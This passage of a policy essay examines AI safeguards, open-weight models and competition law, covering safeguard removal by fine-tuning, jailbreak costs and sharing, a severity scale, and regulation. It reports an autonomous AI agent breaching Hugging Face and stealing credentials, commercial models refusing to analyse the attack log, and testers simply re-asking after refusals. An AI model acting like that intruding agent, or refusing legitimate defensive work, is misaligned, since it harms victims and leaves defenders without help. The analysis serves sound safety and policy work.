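To protect third parties from people who hold the weights, a developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data to remove, for example, documents about making pathogens more dangerous. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model and trains it not to share what it knows, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the data was filtered, the attacker has to teach the model the subject first.

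*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, report that the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, which would be less than $1 million for a training run that uses $100 million of computing. So the cost is not a major barrier for a developer that can afford to train a model. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

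Finding 300 million tokens of suitable text is probably a greater obstacle than paying for the training, at least for an attacker who doesn't already know the subject. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the attack needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish in under nine hours, at a cost of about $26 if it rents for $3 an hour. If the cost grew in proportion to the model's size, the same attack on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $4,000.

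Filtering also has limits. Casper and colleagues find that it works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. Nobody has shown that filtering can remove hacking ability without also removing the ability to find and fix software flaws. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool.

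Filtering training data does not protect the hospital, because a model trained without virology texts is just as likely to follow an instruction hidden in a letter. The developer pays for the filtering but outsiders get the benefit, so developers have even less commercial incentive to do it than to provide other protection against misuse.

### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. One method, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from the model. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

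It is also hard to tell which methods work, because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis and offers a common test of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes that technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will always remove a safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require substantial resources.

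More durable safeguards would also help some honest deployers, because fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A shop that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about furniture may make it easier to jailbreak, so the shop should test the model again before putting it on its website.

At present, removing a model's safeguards can easily be cheaper than getting around them. Suppose a trillion-parameter open-weight model needs a server with eight chips, at $24 an hour. FAR.AI's lower estimate for the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 was $14,000. An attacker could instead use that money to rent the server for 24 days and run the open-weight model with its safeguards removed and no one watching. That model would be less capable than Fable 5, but still capable enough for many crimes.

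### Hosts as the new holders of attack data

Most businesses don't want to run an eight-chip server, so they pay a host to run the model. Tse and colleagues say the main remaining means of control after release are identity checks and monitoring by hosting platforms and deployers. A platform that only distributes files, as Hugging Face does for most models, can remove a harmful copy but can't see the prompts people give it. A host that runs the model can see every prompt, add a classifier and ban customers. Because it has the weights, it can also train the kind of probe that Anthropic uses, which takes little compute.

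Hosts can protect their customers and third parties by monitoring for misuse, but it is unclear how well this works because there are hardly any public figures on how much misuse they catch. A host that bans a fraudster may only send them to a competitor that offers the same model with fewer checks. Switching is easier than with closed models because the fraudster doesn't have to give up any capability.

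The host does have one advantage over any single open-weight developer, which is that it sees attacks on many models. Suppose it serves 20 models with 5 million requests a day each, and an attack occurs once in 100 million requests, as in the earlier example. The host sees the attack about once a day, while a company serving only one of those models waits 20 days on average. Since attacks on one model often work on others, the host can use what it learns to protect all 20. FICO's Falcon gave thousands of small banks a similar benefit, but it also gave FICO most of the market.

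Open weights could shift concentration from the companies that develop models to the companies that host them. Some of the largest hosts are established cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a developer's model became popular on other companies' servers, those companies would collect much of the data on attacks against it, and the developer would lose access to that data.

Several things limit this. Many hosts can serve the same weights, so customers can switch hosts without changing models, and a host that charges too much for safety will lose business to one that charges less. Business customers often demand zero data retention from hosts as well, which leaves hosts with little to learn from. The attackers a host could learn the most from would probably run the model privately. A host would learn most about prompt injection, because the honest customers who suffer from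 it stay on the service and want help. Those customers are also more willing to pay for robustness to prompt injection than for any other kind.

If defence does concentrate the hosting of open-weight models, it would probably do so less than it might concentrate the market for closed models. A closed developer controls both the model and its defence, whereas a customer using an open-weight model can move it to a host with better monitoring or run it on their own server.

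### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, showed that strong safeguards can harm the people they are meant to protect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's computers. It then stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend, taking many thousands of actions.

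Hugging Face's own AI monitoring flagged the intrusion. To find out what the attacker had done, its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

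According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back about two weeks earlier with a classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often, though it isn't clear whether that classifier caused the refusals. Hugging Face didn't know who the attacker was when it published its account. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own models, in what the same article calls an accidental cyberattack.

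For a buyer, a refusal during a break-in is the worst kind of false positive, more harmful than the earlier example of a programmer losing ten minutes to a blocked request. That risk gives customers a reason to keep an open-weight model ready even if they prefer a closed one for everyday work, and Boudier (2026) explains how in *Be Ready Before the Attack*. GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because it did not refuse to handle attack code. CAISI had also found that the model would help build working attacks when asked.

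Hugging Face benefits when companies use open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). In its own account, the company is more restrained. It advises defenders to have a model ready on their own servers, but adds, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

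Closed providers could fix much of this by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic's programme for defenders does, but that helps only customers who apply before they need it. Hugging Face also had the hardware and engineers to run a very large model at short notice, whereas a dentist's practice would need to hire a security company that has them.

### How long a leader's safeguards protect outsiders

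The availability of open-weight models, which helped Hugging Face, also limits what any closed developer's safeguards can achieve. Suppose 1,000 criminals want help that only one closed model can give, and its safeguards block 990 of them. If an equally capable open-weight model is then released, and 800 of the 990 can run it or find someone who will, the closed model's safeguards keep only 190 from getting help, even though they are as robust as before.

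Open-weight models have been catching up to closed ones faster, at least at hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in most of 2025, open-weight models matched closed ones released 6 to 10 months earlier. By July 2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, the testers asked again.

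The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Provos (2026) concludes in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that blocking one model achieves little, because attackers can run the same work on another. Provos, a security engineer, used the open model GLM-5.2 to break out of QEMU, a program that isolates one computer system inside another. The flaw was in a component intended for teaching, which makes the result less alarming, but it still supports the view that an open model with good supporting software can do serious security work.

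The argument is weaker for the newest abilities. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps UK AISI has seen, and it doesn't know whether open models will match them as quickly. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared in July, UK AISI and CAISI judged it significantly below the most recent leading models. For these abilities, strong safeguards on closed models still provide time to adapt, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

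Whether a few months is enough depends on how defenders use the time. According to a Verizon report that Provos cites, companies in 2025 took a median of 43 days to deal with software flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, well within a four-month buffer. But the companies completely fixed only 26 percent of those flaws.

A shorter buffer also weakens the case for concentration. If governments reward the leading developers for preventing misuse, for instance by letting only them sell the most capable models, the public gets less in return once anyone can download a similar model. Some governments may respond by trying to restrict open weights, which would protect the leaders' position as well as the public.

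Protection against prompt injection keeps its value even when criminals can run open models without safeguards. A bank still needs its AI agent to resist hidden instructions, and it needs more protection if a criminal uses a copy of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed to write better attacks. The bank can get that protection from a closed developer, or from a host or security company that defends an open model, so the developers with the strongest safeguards will have to compete for its business.

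## What competition policy can do

The leading AI developers compete for customers, but they also tell each other about attacks. Sharing this information can make the participants safer while leaving other companies further behind. Competition law affects who may take part, and safety rules affect how much a company must spend on defence before it can sell anything.

### The Frontier Model Forum

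The main channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as likely attackers and their methods, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is meant for serious dangers, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

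The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on requests that could serve good or bad ends. The update doesn't report how many jailbreaks members exchanged or whether any member's defences measurably improved. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out terms that let members use what they receive to improve safeguards, test models and generate training data, but only for safety and security.

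Only member firms get this information, and in May 2026 the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That leaves out five of the eight developers compared earlier (Nvidia, SpaceXAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI), as well as independent hosts and the security companies that sell classifiers to small deployers. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", so small start-ups may wait a long time.

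The earlier example of a rare attack shows how exclusion could disadvantage a small company. Suppose each of the six members handles a billion requests a day, and the attack appears once in every 100 million. A member working alone needs ten days to collect 100 examples for a classifier, but together the six need less than two. An outsider with 10 million requests a day needs about two years and nine months, which is 100 times as long as a member working alone and 600 times as long as the pool. If the outsider joined, it would get its examples as quickly as Google does, while contributing one every ten days. Members would therefore gain little by admitting it, though they would also lose little.

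Membership doesn't guarantee good defences, though. Google helped found the Forum, yet its model was far easier to break than Anthropic's or OpenAI's in FAR.AI's comparison. A start-up that uses public information well could do better than a member that neglects what it receives.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that some of these, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The table applies these two standards to AI companies, drawing partly on examples from *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety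 Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

| What competing developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks and fixes | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Exchange signs of fraudulent accounts, then decide separately whom to ban | Rule of reason, with more risk if the account belongs to a competitor |
| Agree to refuse service to the same competitor | Possibly an illegal boycott |
| Agree to pause development if any of their models fails a safety test | Possibly illegal per se, as a limit on output |
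| Agree on a minimum price for their safest models | Illegal per se |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

A safety motive doesn't excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy and dangerous work.

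Companies that pool information can also break the law by shutting competitors out. The Associated Press let member newspapers obstruct local rivals that wanted to join and use its news, until the Supreme Court struck down those rules in 1945. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office-supply shops, the Court held that expelling a member isn't illegal per se unless the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. A start-up would struggle to show this about the Forum today, because many jailbreaks are public and a language model can write training examples. The start-up's case would be stronger if the pool became the only good source of rare attacks and large customers insisted on protection against them.

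Companies have little official guidance on how far they can collaborate with competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024. Felstead suggests that the agencies write new guidelines, or that Congress pass a law like the 2015 one that exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust liability.

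In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, responded that companies wanting both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

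Within a week, AI users in Florida and California had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit concerns possible harm to paying subscribers. The Trump administration has since called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

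Companies don't need an antitrust exemption to share jailbreaks, because sharing them doesn't limit what anyone produces. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it doesn't name the experts or count their answers. Several of the experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. The Department could make open admission to the sharing group a condition of a favourable letter.

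Joint standards deserve more suspicion than joint lists of jailbreaks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

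In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to them. An AI standard could do similar damage if it required methods the founders already use, even though cheaper ones work as well. Giving start-ups and customers votes would make that less likely, as would judging a system by how well it resists attack instead of how many people guard it.

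### Sharing information about copiers

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which means querying a model at huge scale, against its owner's terms, to train another model on the answers. The companies have good security reasons to cooperate. Copiers use networks of fake accounts and move between providers, as Zhipu's employees did. The copy may also have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

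But a company that copies a model is also a competitor, often one with lower prices. A start-up might pay for an account in its own name and train a small coding model on 50,000 of the provider's answers, even though the provider's terms forbid such training. It would have broken a contract, but it wouldn't have stolen anyone's password or built a weapon. If three leading developers cut it off in the same week, they would be protecting their sales at least as much as the public.

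The Forum's own terms offer a way to separate the two. Fake identities, stolen cards and relay networks count as threats, and members can share signs of them for security purposes. A customer's plan to sell a rival product is not a security threat, so members should not share it. Each company should also decide for itself whom to ban, and give customers a way to appeal. A company that detects distillation only by the volume and pattern of requests will sometimes mistake an ordinary researcher for someone copying its model, and a shared list would spread that mistake to other members.

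Regulators have not yet said which kinds of collaboration they would consider unlawful. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the anti-copying effort. He was open to "creative solutions" but promised to crack down on unlawful collaboration.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

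The suspension of Fable 5 depended partly on how serious one jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure this. Two weeks after the order, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the jailbreak's severity was still disputed. By then, Anthropic had begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could find it. The total gives a level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get, it stays at CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

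Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it back then could have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner can find the flaw.

This method happens to favour followers over leaders. The first developer to release a model with a new hacking ability risks the highest scores. Once similar models are widely available, a jailbreak of a newcomer's model adds little to what attackers can already do, so it scores low. The method would also have favoured Anthropic in June, since Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. Measuring what attackers gain is sensible, but officials should remember that a company with a stake in the scores helped to write the rule.

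A published scale helps a small developer decide, at almost no cost, which reports need urgent attention. It gives attackers little new information. Its main weakness is that developers may still do the grading themselves. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that developers have an incentive to play down the jailbreaks that outsiders report, and proposes that an independent body grade them instead.

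### When a safety rule becomes a barrier

Provos argued in July 2026 that Anthropic's proposals for regulation would protect Anthropic. The company already pays for safety teams, outside evaluators and lawyers. If the law required all of these before a model could be released, Anthropic's costs would hardly change, but a challenger would have to start paying for them before it could sell anything. Customers could then lose cheaper substitutes such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

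Two common replies are that size thresholds spare small firms and that uniform rules stop companies from undercutting each other on safety. Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion a year, and strict safeguards would cost either one $50 million. If only one adopts them, it loses $200 million of profit to the other as customers annoyed by false positives switch.

| | Rival has weak safeguards | Rival has strict safeguards |
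|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit with weak safeguards | $1,000 million | $1,200 million |
| Developer's profit with strict safeguards | $750 million | $950 million |

Each developer does better with weak safeguards whatever the other does, so without a rule neither adopts strict ones. A rule that binds both costs each only $50 million. But the same rule would keep out an entrant that expected to earn $40 million a year, so Provos and the rule's defenders can both be right. Exempting the entrant would let it enter the market, but it could then win customers with weaker safeguards, which partly brings back the original problem. This effect is small while the entrant's model is far behind the leaders' and becomes large once it has caught up.

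Existing laws and Anthropic's proposal draw the line in different places. Several use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model.

| Rule | Who has the main duties | What the duties are |
|---|---|---|
| California's law, in force since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents |
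| New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, on a similar revenue test | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Assess and reduce serious risks, often with outside evaluators, and report incidents |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | Developers with a model above 10²⁵ operations and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Undergo outside evaluation and report regularly, with fines and court-ordered pauses possible |

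At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for hostile fine-tuning, 10²⁵ operations cost about $21 million and 10²⁶ about $210 million, so a firm that has never spent $21 million on a training run is below every threshold in the table. Some much bigger projects are too, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model doesn't normally take on the EU's duties for that model unless it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

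California's and New York's laws are poor examples of Provos's moat. They mostly require a large developer to publish its own safety plans and follow them, without prescribing a rival's methods. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a firm just over California's revenue threshold and 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion. The EU's rules are more of a worry for entrants because they can apply to a firm with little revenue, though the code allows small companies simpler ways to comply.

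Provos's argument is stronger against Anthropic's framework. The revenue test would probably have exempted Z.ai in 2025, but the spending test could cover a well-funded challenger before it sells anything. Anthropic also proposes to replace the computing threshold with a capability test as training gets cheaper. As Provos points out, that could cover cheap open-weight models, and American restrictions on those would bind law-abiding American users more than anyone else. Neither Provos nor Ferguson names a company that safety rules have kept out of the market.

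The bills before Congress in December 2026 go further than the state laws. That month, the AI policy publication Transformer described three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the gate that Provos fears, because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Waiting for approval can hurt a small firm more than paperwork does. The start-up described earlier, with $10 million in cash and costs of $2.5 million a month, would spend three-quarters of its cash during a three-month wait to launch its first product.

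The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. As British payment firms showed, liability gives companies of every size a reason to invest in defence. But liability can ruin a small firm unless it comes with a cap or affordable insurance. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is less clear what an entrant would have to build.

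### Letting entrants into the pool

Some officials see no reason to act on concentration yet. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* quoted Ryan Baasch of the White House, who counted at least five frontier labs and considered the market competitive. Even if the market is competitive, helping entrants defend their models against adversarial attacks can be worthwhile when it also makes the public safer.

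Opening the Forum would be the most direct way to do that. It could publish its admission criteria, base fees on revenue, and require every member to contribute what it sees, as FICO requires of the banks in its Falcon pool. Admitting hosts and security suppliers would probably help small deployers more than admitting them directly, since one supplier can protect hundreds of deployers.

More members also make a leak more likely. If each has a 2 percent chance of leaking the collection in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 11 percent with six members and 64 percent with 50. Attackers could use any leaked jailbreaks that still work. The Forum could reduce this risk by giving newer members attacks only after the affected developers have fixed them. That would still help an entrant, because an attack that no longer works on Claude may well work on the entrant's model.

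Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on one that has handled software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports from anyone it had vetted, tell every affected developer at the same time, and keep the details secret for a limited period. This would fix a problem with bug bounties, whose secrecy is meant to protect the public but can keep useful knowledge inside the largest firms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it's unclear whether these let a researcher warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks does let researchers warn other companies.

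Both bodies would need only the attacks, with names and personal details removed, and not customers' conversations. Personal details are harder to remove from information about suspected attackers, and an innocent person on a shared list of suspects could lose access to several services. Access to shared attacks also helps only the companies that use them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

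### Access to attack data on fair terms

A stronger measure would force the largest providers to license data from their own logs. The closest precedent is in web search, where the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data about searches and clicks on fair terms. In the United States, a court ordered Google in 2025 to share some search data, but only after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly, and no court has made a similar finding about attack data.

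Privacy rules would remove much of the value of sharing AI logs. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, complained that Google's method of anonymising search data dropped about 99 percent of distinct queries because too few people had made them. Entrants lack examples of rare attacks, and the same method would drop those first. Providers could instead have a model write new examples of each attack, without any customer's words. These would be less realistic but safer to share.

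Compulsory licensing could also discourage providers from collecting the data. Anthropic lost business by insisting on 30-day logs, and it would have less reason to insist again if competitors could get the resulting data at cost. Customers who accepted the logs for their own protection might object to having them sold. Attackers could also benefit if they were able to pose as start-ups and buy attack methods. The rule would therefore need vetted buyers and a delay, and many of the attacks would be out of date by the time the data was released. For now, the case for compulsory licensing seems weaker than the case for opening the voluntary pool.

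### Public testing

Government testing could help small developers more, because it would give them evidence to show customers. A bank that has never heard of a start-up could look up how the start-up's agent did against the same prompt injections as Claude or ChatGPT. At the earlier estimate of $1 million for 5,000 hours of expert red-teaming, testing 20 small developers a year would cost $20 million. Automated attacks like FAR.AI's would cost far less and might be enough for the weaker models.

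Leading developers also have an advantage in government testing. In its June commitments to the US government, Anthropic promised to have technical staff work alongside official evaluators and to supply computing power for their research, neither of which a start-up can offer. Government institutes could reserve some of their testing time for small companies and choose among applicants by lot.

Criminals can learn from public scores which model is easiest to break. But when breaking a weak model costs $58, they can find that out without the scores, while customers usually can't. Institutes can publish results without the prompts that worked, after giving the developer a few weeks to fix the problem. This testing needs no customer data, so it raises fewer privacy problems than sharing logs.

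### Shared safeguards as a public good

A published classifier is a public good, because one company's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods. If a classifier costs $50 million to build and is worth $200,000 to each of 500 small deployers, it is worth $100 million in total, but none of them would build it alone. A government or a group of large firms could pay for it instead, as Microsoft did with PhotoDNA.

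Most free classifiers are by-products of large companies' own work. Public money would be better spent on what those companies leave out, such as less common languages, updates after each new attack, and running costs like those IFTAS couldn't cover for Mastodon.

Delivering a shared classifier involves a conflict between keeping data private and keeping the classifier secret. A hospital can run a downloaded classifier without showing its records to anyone, but attackers can practise on their own copies. A central service would prevent that, but the hospital would have to send it patients' letters. One compromise is to publish a basic classifier and let security suppliers adapt private versions for their customers. This would also keep small deployers from all having exactly the same weaknesses.

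### Mergers that involve safety suppliers

If small developers depend on outside suppliers, it matters who owns those suppliers. Security companies have already bought several. That may be harmless or even helpful, since these companies have no AI model of their own to favour. A purchase by a leading AI developer would be more troubling. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from each of 50 clients, and ten of them compete with its new owner. Cutting off those ten would cost $10 million a year, so the owner would profit if it could earn more than that from customers the ten rivals lost.

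When a developer that sells no classifiers to outsiders buys a classifier supplier, the usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, doesn't rise for the classifier market. The American merger guidelines do cover deals that would let a firm limit rivals' access to something they need. Godoy reported that Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division before Assefi, also called conduct that "forecloses access to key inputs" in AI a legitimate concern. But companies don't have to notify the American authorities of most deals worth less than about $130 million, and a young safety supplier may well cost less than that.

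Authorities could ask leading developers to report such purchases voluntarily, and approve them on condition that the supplier keeps serving competitors. They should also protect the clients' logs, which contain customers' conversations and show which attacks worked on the clients' models. Without a barrier between the supplier and its new parent, a developer could learn its competitors' weaknesses by buying the company they hired to fix them. Merger review is confidential, so it shouldn't reveal anything useful to attackers. But blocking every deal would be a mistake, because a developer can build a supplier's methods into its model, and founders may be less willing to start safety companies that they can't sell.

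### Duties that follow the risk

Laws could also base duties on what a model can do and how people use it, with company size affecting only fees and deadlines. A five-person firm is dangerous if its model can design a pathogen, but not if it runs a furniture shop's chatbot, even on a very large model. Most entrants would therefore have light duties. Entry would be harder, by design, for a small developer with a dangerous model, which would need some of the same protections as Anthropic. Free government testing and faster decisions could reduce that burden without lowering the standard.

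Capability is harder to measure than revenue, and a developer may not know which side of the line a model falls on until training ends. Regulators could publish the tests they will use but keep some questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to fail them on purpose. Judging models by what they add to existing tools, as the severity scale does for jailbreaks, would also help, because the duties would relax as similar abilities became common.

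When companies must report incidents, a regulator rarely needs a user's full conversation to understand what happened, and public reports should leave out any attack that still works. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less information with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report it to the government. A law could avoid this by requiring reports only of actual harm or serious near misses, so that a start-up could share a newly discovered jailbreak without first consulting a lawyer.
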